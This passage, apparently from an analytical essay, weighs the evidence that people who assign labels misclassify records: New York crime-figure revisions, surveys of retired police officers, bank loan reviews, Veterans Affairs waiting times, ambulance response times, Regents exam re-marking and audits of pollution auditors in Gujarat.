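New York's revisions come from the police department itself, so they are weaker evidence than a re-audit. Vital City found that 95 monthly totals increased by an average of 2.7%, which means that roughly 3,000 major crimes are missing from the first count of a year. The increases ranged from under 1% to just over 6%. The yearly average stayed between 1.7% and 3.3% until 2023, was 3.2% in 2024 and reached 4.5% in 2025. Older months have had more time to accumulate corrections, so time can't explain why recent months have changed more.

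The department compares the new month's first count with last year's revised figure, so even a steady undercount distorts the trend. Comparing one first count with another would distort it little. If crime has not changed and the usual revision is 2.7%, the announcement will show a fall of 2.6%. With a revision of 4.5%, the false fall is 4.3%. In January 2025, the department announced 25 murders, down from 33 a year earlier, a fall of about a quarter. A year later, the 25 had been revised to 30, and the fall was only 9%. At the end of 2023, the mayor and the police announced that crime had declined over the year, but by spring the revised figures showed a rise.

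New facts explain some of these changes, and an officer who didn't foresee them hasn't downgraded a crime. Late deaths raise the murder count, and late hospital reports like the one on the broken jaw help explain why felony assault rises by 4.4% on average. Burglary rises by 5.0%, partly because investigators discover that a shop had already banned the person they arrested for stealing. The ban made it unlawful for that person to enter, so the theft is reclassified as a burglary.

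Murder is the clearest example of a label that changes when medical facts arrive late, but it accounts for very little of the total revision. The city's count of major crimes for February 2025 rose by 429 between the first announcement and the figure published a year later. Only five of the added crimes were murders, and 27 were subway crimes of any kind. Felony assault and grand larceny (the more serious thefts) together make up about two-thirds of a typical month's revision. An X-ray might justify many of the changes to assaults, but hardly any of the changes to thefts. Some of the theft changes also have innocent explanations, such as evidence of credit card fraud that arrives after the first report. The monthly totals don't show how many labels were wrong on the day an officer chose them.

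The department's auditors also concentrate on crimes that officers have labelled too leniently, because an understated crime can delay the detectives. Vital City gives this largely one-sided review as one reason why corrections tend to raise the figures. The 95 increases in a row are therefore good evidence that first announcements are too low by the department's own final standard, but they do little to show that officers deliberately made them low.

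### A favourable review of New York's checks

The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say* reports a more reassuring study by Dennis Smith of New York University and Robert Purtell of the State University of New York at Albany. They compared the New York police department's quality controls with those of eight other large departments and judged New York's the most robust. They concluded that the public could be reasonably assured that the department's data were accurate and complete. The state comptroller had reached a similar conclusion in a smaller study in 2000.

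According to the department, auditors arrived unannounced at each precinct twice a year and sampled 300 complaints. They compared the handwritten reports with the official records and telephoned some of the victims. A second unit compared the listed offence with the officer's written account in a larger number of cases. Telephoning victims is especially valuable, because an officer who wants to downgrade a crime can also write a milder account of it. Smith and Purtell reviewed the design of these checks, but they did not watch the auditors at work, test the accuracy of their sampling, or relabel any complaints themselves.

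Samples of this size work well for estimating an error rate, but much less well for finding a few falsified reports. Suppose a precinct takes 5,000 complaints in six months and someone has falsified 10 of them. A random sample of 300 has only a 46% chance of including any of those 10.

Smith and Purtell also checked the crime figures for signs of downgrading. Grand larceny is a major crime and petty larceny is not, so officers who wanted to improve the figures could record expensive thefts as petty ones. The ratio of petty to grand larceny hardly changed from year to year, which Smith took as a sign that there was no systematic downgrading. This is a reasonable test for a sudden increase in downgrading, but it can't detect a constant amount. If officers downgraded 10% of grand larcenies every year, the ratio would be wrong but stable. Inflation weakens the test further, because New York treats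 most thefts as grand larceny only above a fixed value of $1,000. Rising prices should push more thefts over that threshold, so a flat ratio could hide a slow increase in downgrading.

Burglary allows a similar comparison between precincts. An officer can keep a break-in out of the major crime count by recording it as trespassing or lost property. A precinct with an unusually high ratio of these minor reports to burglaries deserves a closer look. But it may simply have more trespassers or more careless residents, and only someone who rereads the reports can tell the difference.

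### Two reviews of bad loans

A bank that labels a loan as bad usually has to set money aside for the expected loss, which reduces its profit and its capital. It can delay this by continuing to call the loan sound while easing the terms for a struggling borrower or lending the borrower enough to keep up the payments. Supervisors can check the label by reading the loan files.

The European Central Bank organised such a review in 2014, before it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. National supervisors and outside auditors examined files at 130 banks as they stood at the end of 2013. The banks themselves counted about €743 billion of non-performing exposures, which are mostly bad loans. The review raised the total by 18%, to about €879 billion.

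Part of the increase came from a change of definition. Countries had used different rules, so the review first restated the figures under a common one, which covered anything more than 90 days overdue, impaired or in default. This added about €55 billion, but doesn't imply that any bank had broken the rule it was using. The other €81 billion or so was added when reviewers relabelled loans after reading the files and extended those results to similar loans that nobody had reread. Corrected labels added about 11% to the banks' original total. The reviewers may have benefited somewhat from hindsight, since they read the files several months after the date they were assessing.

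The Reserve Bank of India began its own asset quality review in 2015. Bad loans rose from 5.1% of Indian banks' lending in September 2015 to 7.6% in March 2016, but the causes are harder to separate here. Part of the rise came from examiners correcting the banks' labels. The rules had also become stricter, because since April 2015 the Reserve Bank had no longer let banks keep calling a loan sound after easing its terms for a borrower in difficulty. Many borrowers, particularly in steel and power, were also in real and growing trouble.

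Comparing two assessments of the same bank's loans on the same date avoids most of this problem. Yes Bank, a private lender, originally reported ₹7.5 billion of bad loans for March 2016, while the Reserve Bank's examiners found ₹49.3 billion, more than six times as much. This was an extreme case, and banks had to publish such differences only when they were large. The examiners found no difference at Yes Bank for March 2018.

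### Different banks' estimates for the same borrower

Large banks also estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and regulators use these estimates to decide how much capital a bank must hold. A lower estimate usually means a lower requirement. When several banks lend to a company together, each makes its own estimate for the same borrower, so researchers can compare the estimates without rereading the files.

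Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks' risk estimates for large American corporate loans. Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities than other lenders to the same company. The pattern held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be only that some banks are always more optimistic than others. This is closer to evidence of motive than a re-audit is, because the estimates were lowest at the banks that had the most to gain from low estimates. But the same pattern would appear whether risk managers at weak banks sincerely gave borrowers the benefit of the doubt or knew their estimates were too low.

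## Surveys and testimony from people who assigned the labels

An officer who records a robbery as a lesser crime usually knows why, but researchers can't reliably learn the reason by rereading the report. They can ask officers, who may forget, bear grudges or protect themselves. The best-known attempts to do this come from New York, where police commanders have had to answer for their precincts' crime figures at regular meetings called Compstat since 1994.

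### Two surveys of retired New York officers

In 2008 two criminologists, John Eterno and Eli Silverman, surveyed retired officers who had held the rank of captain or higher. They mailed 1,200 questionnaires, according to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank whose magazine attacked the study, and 491 people replied. Of the 309 Compstat-era retirees who answered the question, 157 said they were aware of changes to crime reports. Many changes are proper, like the upgrade after the broken jaw, so Eterno and Silverman also asked whether the changes were ethical. Of the 160 people who rated them, 53.8% called them highly unethical. So about half of the 309 reported knowing of any change, which is the headline figure, and about 28% reported knowing of a highly unethical one.

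*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) analyses a larger survey from March 2012. The survey went by email to 4,069 retirees of all ranks, and 1,962 replied (48.2%). The main question was whether they had "personal knowledge" of anyone altering crime reports to improve the numbers. Respondents also rated how hard managers had pressed precinct staff to downgrade major crimes, from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

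| Year of retirement | Knew of at least one altered report | Knew of five or more | Average pressure to downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–93 | 30.3% | 15.4% | 3.8 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 13.4% | 4.2 |
| 2002–12 | 55.5% | 28.5% | 5.6 |

Eterno and colleagues conclude that manipulation became much more common after 2002. But the table groups officers by when they retired, not by when the events happened, and the questionnaire told anyone who had retired since 1994 to count only events since 1994. Someone who retired in 1996 was therefore reporting on two or three years, and someone who retired in 2012 on 18. If every officer had the same chance each year of learning about an altered report, and the last group had three times as many years to report on as the middle group, the rate would rise from 34.5% in the middle group to 72% in the last (1 − 0.655³) without any increase in manipulation.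 Real officers' chances differ, so 72% is too high, but the rise from 34.5% to 55.5% is still weak evidence of a change.

The officers who retired before 1994 make a better comparison. They answered for their whole careers, and only 30.3% knew of a case, although some had to think back more than 20 years. The pressure ratings, which depend less on how many years an officer was describing, also rose.

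Fewer than half of the 4,069 retirees replied to the email, and those who had seen manipulation may have been more eager to reply. But even if no one who didn't reply knew of a case, at least 758 (18.6%) of the retirees did.

### What the officers described

The written comments are more informative than the percentages. They describe methods that an auditor would find hard to detect from the paperwork. Many of the comments come from Eterno and Silverman (2012), an early summary of the results.

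| Method | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Demanding receipts, or making victims come to the station, until they give up | No report |
| Recording a theft as lost property | A lost property report |
| Valuing goods stolen from a shop at their wholesale price | A petty theft with a plausible value |
| Splitting a robbery into a theft and an assault | Two misdemeanors |
| Treating several burglaries in one apartment building as one | One burglary |
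| Rewriting a complaint and photocopying the officer's signature onto it | An account that fits its label |

Auditors can detect some of these by telephoning victims, as New York's did, or by listening to the original calls, as HMIC did in England and Wales. Neither method finds a victim who gave up at the front desk. HMIC could audit only the reporting routes that produced 92% of recorded crime, which excluded reports made at police station counters.

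English police use similar terms. Civitas' *Police failure to record crime under-estimated by HMIC* gives the account of Rodger Patrick, a former chief inspector in West Midlands Police, who describes "cuffing", or making a crime disappear by not recording it. He considered under-recording the most common kind of manipulation. It was also the most common error in HMIC's re-audit, which counted errors whether or not they were deliberate.

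### The Schoolcraft recordings

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his supervisors. At a roll call on 12 October 2009, one of them told officers not to take a robbery report if the victim would not go back to the station to see the detectives. This instruction broke the department's rules. Later that month, police entered Schoolcraft's apartment and took him against his will to a hospital, where he spent six days in a psychiatric ward.

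The department's Quality Assurance Division investigated Schoolcraft's allegations and finished its report in June 2010, but the public learned of it only when a journalist obtained it in 2012. According to Silverman and Eterno's *Expert Report*, the division confirmed nearly all of his allegations about the precinct's crime reports. Schoolcraft's lawyers had hired Silverman and Eterno for his lawsuit against the city, so they were not neutral, but the recording and the internal investigation don't depend on their opinion. Both are much stronger evidence of intent than a survey answer because others could check them. They still cover only one precinct, and the recorded instruction doesn't show how many robbery victims officers turned away.

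### Objections to the New York surveys

Critics of the 2008 survey suspected that the retirees held grudges. The Manhattan Institute article points to bitter comments about favouritism and claims that the captains' union paid for the study. Eterno and Silverman reply that a grant from Molloy College paid for it, and that the union only gave them access to its retired members. For the 2012 survey they used the police department's database of retirees, which the department maintains partly so that it can call on them in an emergency. They argue that retirees who volunteer for this are more likely to favour the department than to resent it.

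That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out resentment among those who chose to answer. In the 2012 data, each extra point of reported pressure to downgrade was associated with 36% higher odds of reporting manipulation. Pressure may well have caused the manipulation, but resentful retirees who exaggerated both answers would produce the same correlation.

The article also objects that knowing of misconduct doesn't show how often it happens. Any retired editor at the New York Times could truthfully say they knew of a reporter who invented quotes, since they all know about Jayson Blair, whom the newspaper forced out in 2003. Eterno and Silverman responded by asking about "personal knowledge" in 2012 and asking for the number of instances. But Eterno and colleagues concede that officers could have gotten such knowledge from someone else, which weakens their claim elsewhere in their paper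 that officers reported only their own experiences.

Several officers may also have recalled the same event. The 87 captains who knew of highly unethical changes in 2008 could have been describing 87 separate incidents or far fewer. Eterno and colleagues think such overlap is very unlikely in the larger survey, because the respondents worked in different decades and across 76 precincts and many other commands, and their comments don't appear to repeat any event. But most respondents ticked a box without describing the event, so nobody can check how often two of them meant the same one. The survey also didn't collect the number of reports each officer had handled properly, which is needed to calculate a misclassification rate.

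Other former commanders remember the department punishing falsification severely. Steve McAllister, who ran a Brooklyn precinct, called falsification "a career-ender". The Manhattan Institute article counts 11 confirmed cases of intentional misreporting since 2002, over which four commanders lost their commands. It adds that the misclassification rate in the department's own audits fell from 4.4% in 2000 to 1.5% in 2009, though the survey suggests that manipulation grew over the same period.

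These accounts can both be true. The prospect of losing a command deters falsification that auditors are likely to find, so a commander under pressure would do better to discourage complaints or have them rewritten. A falling error rate in the surviving reports would then be compatible with either more manipulation overall or a more honest department, and the survey can't show which happened.

Both surveys are consistent with a real fall in crime in New York. Homicides, which are very hard to hide, fell by 77%. In the 2012 survey, about 60% of respondents lacked confidence in the official decline of about 80% since 1990, but most of these doubters agreed that crime had gone down. Those who believed in a smaller decline guessed 42% on average.

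### The staff survey in England and Wales

In August 2014, during its inspection of crime recording, HMIC put a confidential questionnaire for police officers and staff on its website. More than 17,000 people responded, and about 8,600 said they made decisions about recording crime. Of these, 39% reported that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*. About a fifth said that in the previous six months they had been under pressure not to record a crime.

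Respondents most often blamed their immediate supervisors or senior managers, but the "other pressures" included heavy workloads, the end of a shift and the influence of colleagues. An exhausted officer who leaves a minor crime unrecorded at the end of a shift unintentionally makes the figures look better, so the 39% can't be read as the share who saw manipulation.

The 39% figure can't be applied to the whole police service. HMIC warned that the respondents had selected themselves, that large forces might dominate the results, and that some people might have answered twice or not worked for the police. But 39% of 8,600 is more than 3,300 responses, too many to dismiss as complaints from a few disgruntled people.

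HMIC nevertheless reported that nobody had come forward with firm evidence of dishonest manipulation. In a scathing response, The Justice Gap, a website about law and justice, argued that HMIC had in effect "no-crimed" the allegations against the police, using the term for cancelling a crime record. The criticism is fair insofar as HMIC had evidence beyond the survey. Some forces had admitted past distortion, and HMIC had substantial evidence from one force that performance pressure was influencing recording decisions.

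An officer can truthfully report pressure from a sergeant without having kept an email or remembering the case number, but HMIC would need something of that kind to establish that a particular decision was dishonest. Officers can also resist pressure. The survey is good evidence that many staff felt pressure, but the lack of documents is only weak evidence that they resisted it, because a sergeant can apply pressure in conversation.

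In HMIC's case files, it is hard to infer a motive even when the label is clearly wrong. In one case, someone punched and kicked a young woman and took her new trainers and house keys. The first officer correctly recorded a robbery. A later investigator decided that the shoes had probably fallen off, ignored the keys, and changed the crime to an assault. HMIC found no justification for this, but we can't tell from the file alone whether the investigator was careless or wanted to lower the robbery count.

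### The inquiries in Washington

The dispute over Washington's crime figures shows that people can interpret the same testimony very differently. In October and November 2025, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee interviewed the commanders of the city's seven police districts and one suspended commander. The committee concluded in *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had pressured commanders to manipulate crime data and had sometimes directed them to. The pressure centred on a public daily report that covers only nine categories of felony, according to an extract in Legal Insurrection's *House Oversight Accuses D.C. Police Chief of Manipulating Crime Data* (2025). A crime labelled as an offence just outside those categories would not appear in that report. Smith, who had already announced her resignation, denied wrongdoing.

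Five days later the committee's Democrats published their own report, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). They emphasised that the commanders had all testified to a significant fall in crime since 2023, and accused the administration of lying about crime to justify sending troops to the city. Both parties had a political stake in whether crime had fallen. Crime could have fallen while commanders were under pressure to exaggerate the fall. Homicides, which are difficult to relabel, dropped from 274 in 2023 to 187 in 2024, according to SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*. That drop supports a real decline in crime, but it doesn't support any particular figure for assaults or burglaries.

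In December 2025 the US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, announced that her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She said that a significant number of the reports had been misclassified in ways that made crime look lower. An error rate can't be calculated from "a significant number," and the errors may have been deliberate even though her office brought no charges.

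Her office referred the matter to the police, who finished an internal investigation in May 2026. *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe* (Lybrand, 2026) reports that 13 members of the department were on leave and faced possible dismissal. The interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, declined to describe the findings and insisted that crime had fallen. Some of the 13 were already on leave for other reasons, so the number isn't a count of proven falsifiers. A lawyer for one officer argued that revising reports was common practice, which is a good defence only if the revisions followed the labelling rule.

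In July 2026 the city's inspector general reported a prolonged breakdown in the department's controls but no evidence of intentional manipulation, according to WTOP News' *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (2026). The lack of evidence does not clear the officers, because the inspectors did not set out to test individual cases.

### Waiting times at veterans' hospitals

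The US Department of Veterans Affairs had better evidence of the scale of the problem when a similar scandal broke there in 2014. The department aimed to see patients within 14 days of their "desired date", which a scheduler entered. If the first free appointment was 60 days away, the scheduler could enter the date of that appointment as the desired date and record a wait of zero.

The department's audit that year covered 731 facilities and interviewed 3,772 clinical and administrative staff. Of the scheduling staff, 13% said someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the veteran had asked for. Auditors went to the staff instead of waiting for volunteers, which reduced the self-selection that weakened HMIC's survey. But the staff were speaking to their own employer and may have held back. The 13% is also a share of schedulers, so it doesn't measure how many appointments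 were affected. Some schedulers may have received the instruction once, and others may have followed it every day.

The department's inspector general measured the effect by checking the records of 226 veterans in Phoenix, where the scandal began. Officially, they had waited an average of 24 days for their first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. The interviews showed how staff could make a long wait look short, but the inspector general had to check individual appointments to find out by how much. The result can't be applied nationally, because investigators went to Phoenix in response to allegations of false waiting times there.

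## Experiments and reforms that changed who assigns the label

The investigators in Phoenix could show that the recorded waits were wrong, but not how much smaller the error would have been if someone else had kept the records. The best way to find out is to change the labeller, or the labeller's incentives, while the events stay much the same. If the labels then change, the new arrangement is the likely cause. Randomly assigning events to the new labeller gives the cleanest comparison. A reform that takes effect on a certain date gives a less clean one, because other things may change at the same time.

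Researchers can look for a cluster of results just on the favorable side of a cut-off without waiting for a reform, though this evidence is rougher.

### Ambulances that arrived just in time

From 1996, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Few services met it before 2002, and only three did in the year to March 2001. In 2002 the government made the target part of an annual public rating of zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time would get no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job. In the year to March 2005, 26 of 31 services met the target.

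*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, examined response times. In honest records, the number of calls should decline unevenly but gradually as the response time gets longer, with no sudden change at the eight-minute target. In a third of services, the inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. The plainest cases showed a spike in the number of calls at the target.

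The inspectors also tested whether such breaks could be due to chance. They fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00, and used it to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00 (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). In most of the cases they judged significant, the recorded number lay outside the 95% prediction interval. One service had an innocent spike at every whole minute because its staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

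The corrections explain only part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic ones raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the star ratings made ambulances substantially faster. Wales and Scotland had the same target but no star ratings, and their services reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time.

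The 6% covers altered times but not altered categories. Each service set its own definition of category A, and the share of emergency calls placed in it ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that controllers chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive within eight minutes, or changed it afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Manipulating the category would not create a spike in the recorded times, since every time would be correct.

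Hospitals had a similar target, to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting it, which delayed the start of the recorded wait without falsifying any times. Another target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency admissions within 12 hours, and Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals turned trolleys into "beds" by putting them in hallways. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed recalled doing so. Some patients may have misjudged the time or included the wait in the ambulance.

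### Exam papers marked in the student's own school

New York's Regents exams provide better evidence, because the state changed who marked them. High school students take these exams in five core subjects, each scored from 0 to 100. A score of 65 in every core subject counted towards the standard diploma, and 55 towards a lesser one that the state was phasing out. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, including the essays.

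The rules also required schools to re-mark any maths or science paper that first scored between 60 and 64, and principals could order the same for scores of 50 to 54. Papers that had just passed were not re-marked, so the review was one-sided.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.63 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Scores just below 55 and 65 were unusually rare, and scores at or just above them were unusually common. To estimate how many papers teachers had pushed over the line, they:

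1. counted the papers at each score;
2. fitted a smooth curve to these counts (a sixth-degree polynomial), ignoring the scores close to a pass mark;
3. used the curve to estimate how many papers would have received each of the ignored scores if teachers had paid no attention to the pass mark;
4. averaged the shortage of papers below the pass mark and the surplus at or just above it.

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers with scores from 60 to 64 and 220 at the pass mark of 65, but the actual counts are 580 and 620. The shortage below the pass mark is 420 and the surplus at it is 400. Averaging the two suggests that teachers inflated about 410 papers, or about a third of the 1,220 predicted to score from 60 to 65.

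The marking rules determine which final scores teachers can produce by adding points. An extra point on an English essay usually adds four points to the final score, so a 63 becomes a 67. The surplus in English therefore extends to the high 60s. In maths and science, teachers could usually award just enough partial credit to reach the pass mark, and almost all of the surplus is at exactly 55 and 65.

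By this estimate, teachers inflated 5.7% of all the papers, or roughly 93,000, and 43.9% of those within reach of a pass mark. The second rate ranged from 24% at the 10th percentile of schools to 56% at the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero.

Students could not have produced this pattern by aiming for 65, because only the graders had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. New York's tests don't produce it automatically either. The city's younger pupils took state tests that also had important pass marks, but the state graded those centrally, and the distribution of scores was smooth around the pass mark.

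The scores also count against a more serious objection, that the second marking corrected genuine errors. Honest corrections should have moved some papers well past the pass mark, yet in maths and science the surplus stopped exactly at it. Dee and colleagues concede that one could call the changes corrections, but only of errors that had hurt the student, and only until the student passed. They regard that as manipulation. Individual teachers may still have been sincere. A teacher who rereads a failing essay looking for a missed point will sometimes find one that a neutral reader would also accept, and the score distribution can't distinguish that teacher from one who knowingly awards an undeserved point.

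### What happened when New York changed the marking

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the pattern in February 2011. In May the state's Board of Regents banned schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. In October it barred teachers from marking their own students' state exams, starting in January 2013. New York City tried central marking in 2012, with teachers from other schools marking some of the papers at shared sites. By June, 164 of the 330 high schools in the study were taking part. The table shows the estimated share of papers within reach of 65 whose scores teachers inflated.

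| June exams | Marking arrangements | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with re-marking | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking for pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking for all | None detected | None detected |

The largest fall came in 2011, but it is hard to tell how much of it the ban caused. The ban removed the opportunity to go back to a failed paper. But teachers also knew by then that newspapers had found the spike and might look for it again, so the publicity could have caused some of the fall.

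The change in 2012 gives a better comparison, since both groups of schools had experienced the same publicity and the same ban. Inflation fell by almost 17 percentage points in the pilot schools and by less than one point in the others, a difference of about 16 points attributable to central marking. The pilot schools joined mainly through networks of schools that shared administrative work, not by lottery, but Dee and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in students' earlier test scores. Central marking removed the inflation that remained after the ban, but the comparison can't establish what it would have achieved alone, because no high school used it while re-marking was still allowed.

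When teachers inflated scores, they raised the affected students' chance of graduating from high school by about 17 percentage points. But they also lowered those students' chance of taking the exams needed for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because the students moved on without mastering the introductory course. Most students who narrowly failed after the reforms retook the exam, and many passed.

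### Outside examiners in Italian classrooms

*When the Cat is Near the Mice Won't Play* (Brunello, Bertoni and Rocco, 2013) compared Italian school classes that took tests with an external examiner in the room to classes that took them without one. Classes with an examiner gave 5.5% to 8.5% fewer right answers than classes in schools that had none, depending on the grade and test.

They divided this into two parts. Classes with an examiner did 4.3% to 6.6% worse than other classes in the same school. Classes without an examiner did 1.2% to 1.9% worse if another class in their school had one than if none did, and this indirect effect made up the rest.

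Having a stranger in the room might also lower children's scores by making them nervous. Brunello and colleagues argue from additional evidence that the examiners lowered scores by reducing cheating. The indirect effect supports them because it occurred among children who had no examiner in their room. The study is a natural experiment, so its estimates depend on examiners not having been sent disproportionately to weaker classes or schools.

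It is weaker evidence about labelling than the Regents study, because either the pupils or the teachers could have cheated. If a pupil copies a right answer, "correct" is still the proper label for it, and an examiner who prevents the copying changes what the pupil writes rather than how it is labelled. Only a teacher who alters the answers or the marks falsifies the record, and teachers may do that for reasons unrelated to the result. A study of southern Italy by Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, which Dee and colleagues cite, attributes some score manipulation to teachers who were trying to save effort when they copied out the answer sheets.

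### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire an outside firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories in the normal system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

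The regulator and the researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and drew lots to put about half of them under new rules for two years. The rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen but not where or when.
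4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories still under the old rules, without warning the factories' auditors, and found the auditors' reports unreliable. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

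The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to flatter clients would have had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just inside the limit than to take a measurement.

Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings under the old rules were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat measurements to be within the limit. Under the new rules, this gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, and the average amount by which the auditors' readings understated the repeat measurements fell by nearly 70%.

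Some of the original 29-point gap may reflect real differences in pollution between visits, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, while the colleges arrived unannounced. If so, the gap overstates the number of false reports. Advance notice would not easily explain the improvement, because factories under the new rules also knew their audit dates and had more reason to clean up for them.

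The experiment also shows that the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of rules and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at factories under the new rules.

The factories under the new rules then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. Most of this difference came from cleaner wastewater, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules made the difference larger, and it falls to 0.11 when the influence of the top 1% of readings is limited.

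The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reductions in pollution came from the worst polluters, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. More honest labels therefore reduced pollution without raising the compliance rate much. Reported compliance even fell, because auditors were now reporting more violations.

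Nobody can say which of the four parts produced the effect, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. A factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if someone repeats a few of the auditor's measurements. An auditor who gets a generous flat fee but whose work nobody checks can keep the fee and take a bribe as well.

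The accuracy pay started a year later than the other changes, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend at the start of the second year. That timing is consistent with an effect of the pay, but the lottery didn't decide who got accuracy pay in which year, so this is only a before-and-after comparison. Auditors had also just seen how the formula scored their first-year readings, and that alone could have made them more careful.

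### Why a new labeller may hardly change a clinical trial

In many clinical trials, a panel of outside doctors called a clinical outcome committee assigns the final label instead of the doctors who treat the patients. For example, the committee reads the records of each suspected heart attack and decides whether it was one, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. The committee can overrule many of the treating doctors' labels with almost no change to the trial's conclusion.

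A trial compares two groups, so missing the same share of heart attacks in both doesn't change the percentage the drug appears to prevent. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 80 in the drug group and 100 in the placebo group have heart attacks. The drug prevents a fifth of them. If the local doctors don't know who got the drug and miss one heart attack in five, they will record 64 and 80. A committee that found every missed case would add 36 heart attacks to the total, but the drug would still appear to prevent a fifth.

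If the doctors know who got the drug and believe in it, they may miss 30% of the heart attacks among patients on the drug and only 10% among the others. They will then record 56 heart attacks in the drug group and 90 in the other, and the drug will appear to prevent 38% of heart attacks. In this case an independent committee could change the conclusion, provided it reads the records of patients whom the local doctors labelled healthy. A committee that sees only the cases those doctors refer to it can't find the heart attacks they missed, and their notes may also bias its decisions.

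The value of independent labelling also depends on the kind of outcome. A doctor has little room for judgement in deciding whether a patient has died, more in deciding whether the heart was the cause, and a great deal in rating pain or mood. Independent labelling should therefore matter most in trials where the local assessors know the treatment and the outcome calls for judgement. It should matter little where they don't know the treatment or the outcome is death from any cause.

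Self-assigned labels usually lack this protection. A school that marks its own students' papers knows whose they are. Its pass rate also covers only one group, so there is no comparison in which marking errors could cancel out.

### Where to expect a large effect

Relabelling is easier when scoring leaves room for judgement. Teachers inflated somewhat fewer scores in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions carry more weight, than in English and history. One chemistry exam in 2001 consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, and its score distribution still had a break at the pass marks, but a much smaller one than in similar exams. But people also made up or altered physical measurements, such as particulate readings and ambulance arrival times, when they expected nobody to measure again.

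The clustering of scores also depended on the stakes attached to a cut-off. As the lesser diploma disappeared, the cluster of Regents scores at 55 shrank and the one at 65 grew. Smaller clusters appeared at 75 and 85, which some colleges and high schools used as cut-offs for admission to courses.

People who label outcomes may inflate them for someone else's benefit. Teachers inflated 44.1% of the papers within reach of a pass mark at schools that faced sanctions for poor results, and 43.8% at schools that didn't. Inflation was even more common in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city accountability systems began. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member by meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Their teachers inflated 41.3% of such papers, compared with 44.2% at schools without this incentive. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers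 mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, and that inflating scores had become normal practice.

This is a problem for the simple model in which people relabel when they benefit from it. Evidence from other school systems is mixed. Jacob and Levitt found manipulation in roughly 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms and found that it responded strongly to small changes in incentives, while Lavy found that a bonus scheme for teachers in Israel had no effect on manipulation. Local habits also seem to matter. In New York, a school's rate of inflation in a subject tended to persist if the same teachers stayed, but barely predicted the later rate if all of them had left.

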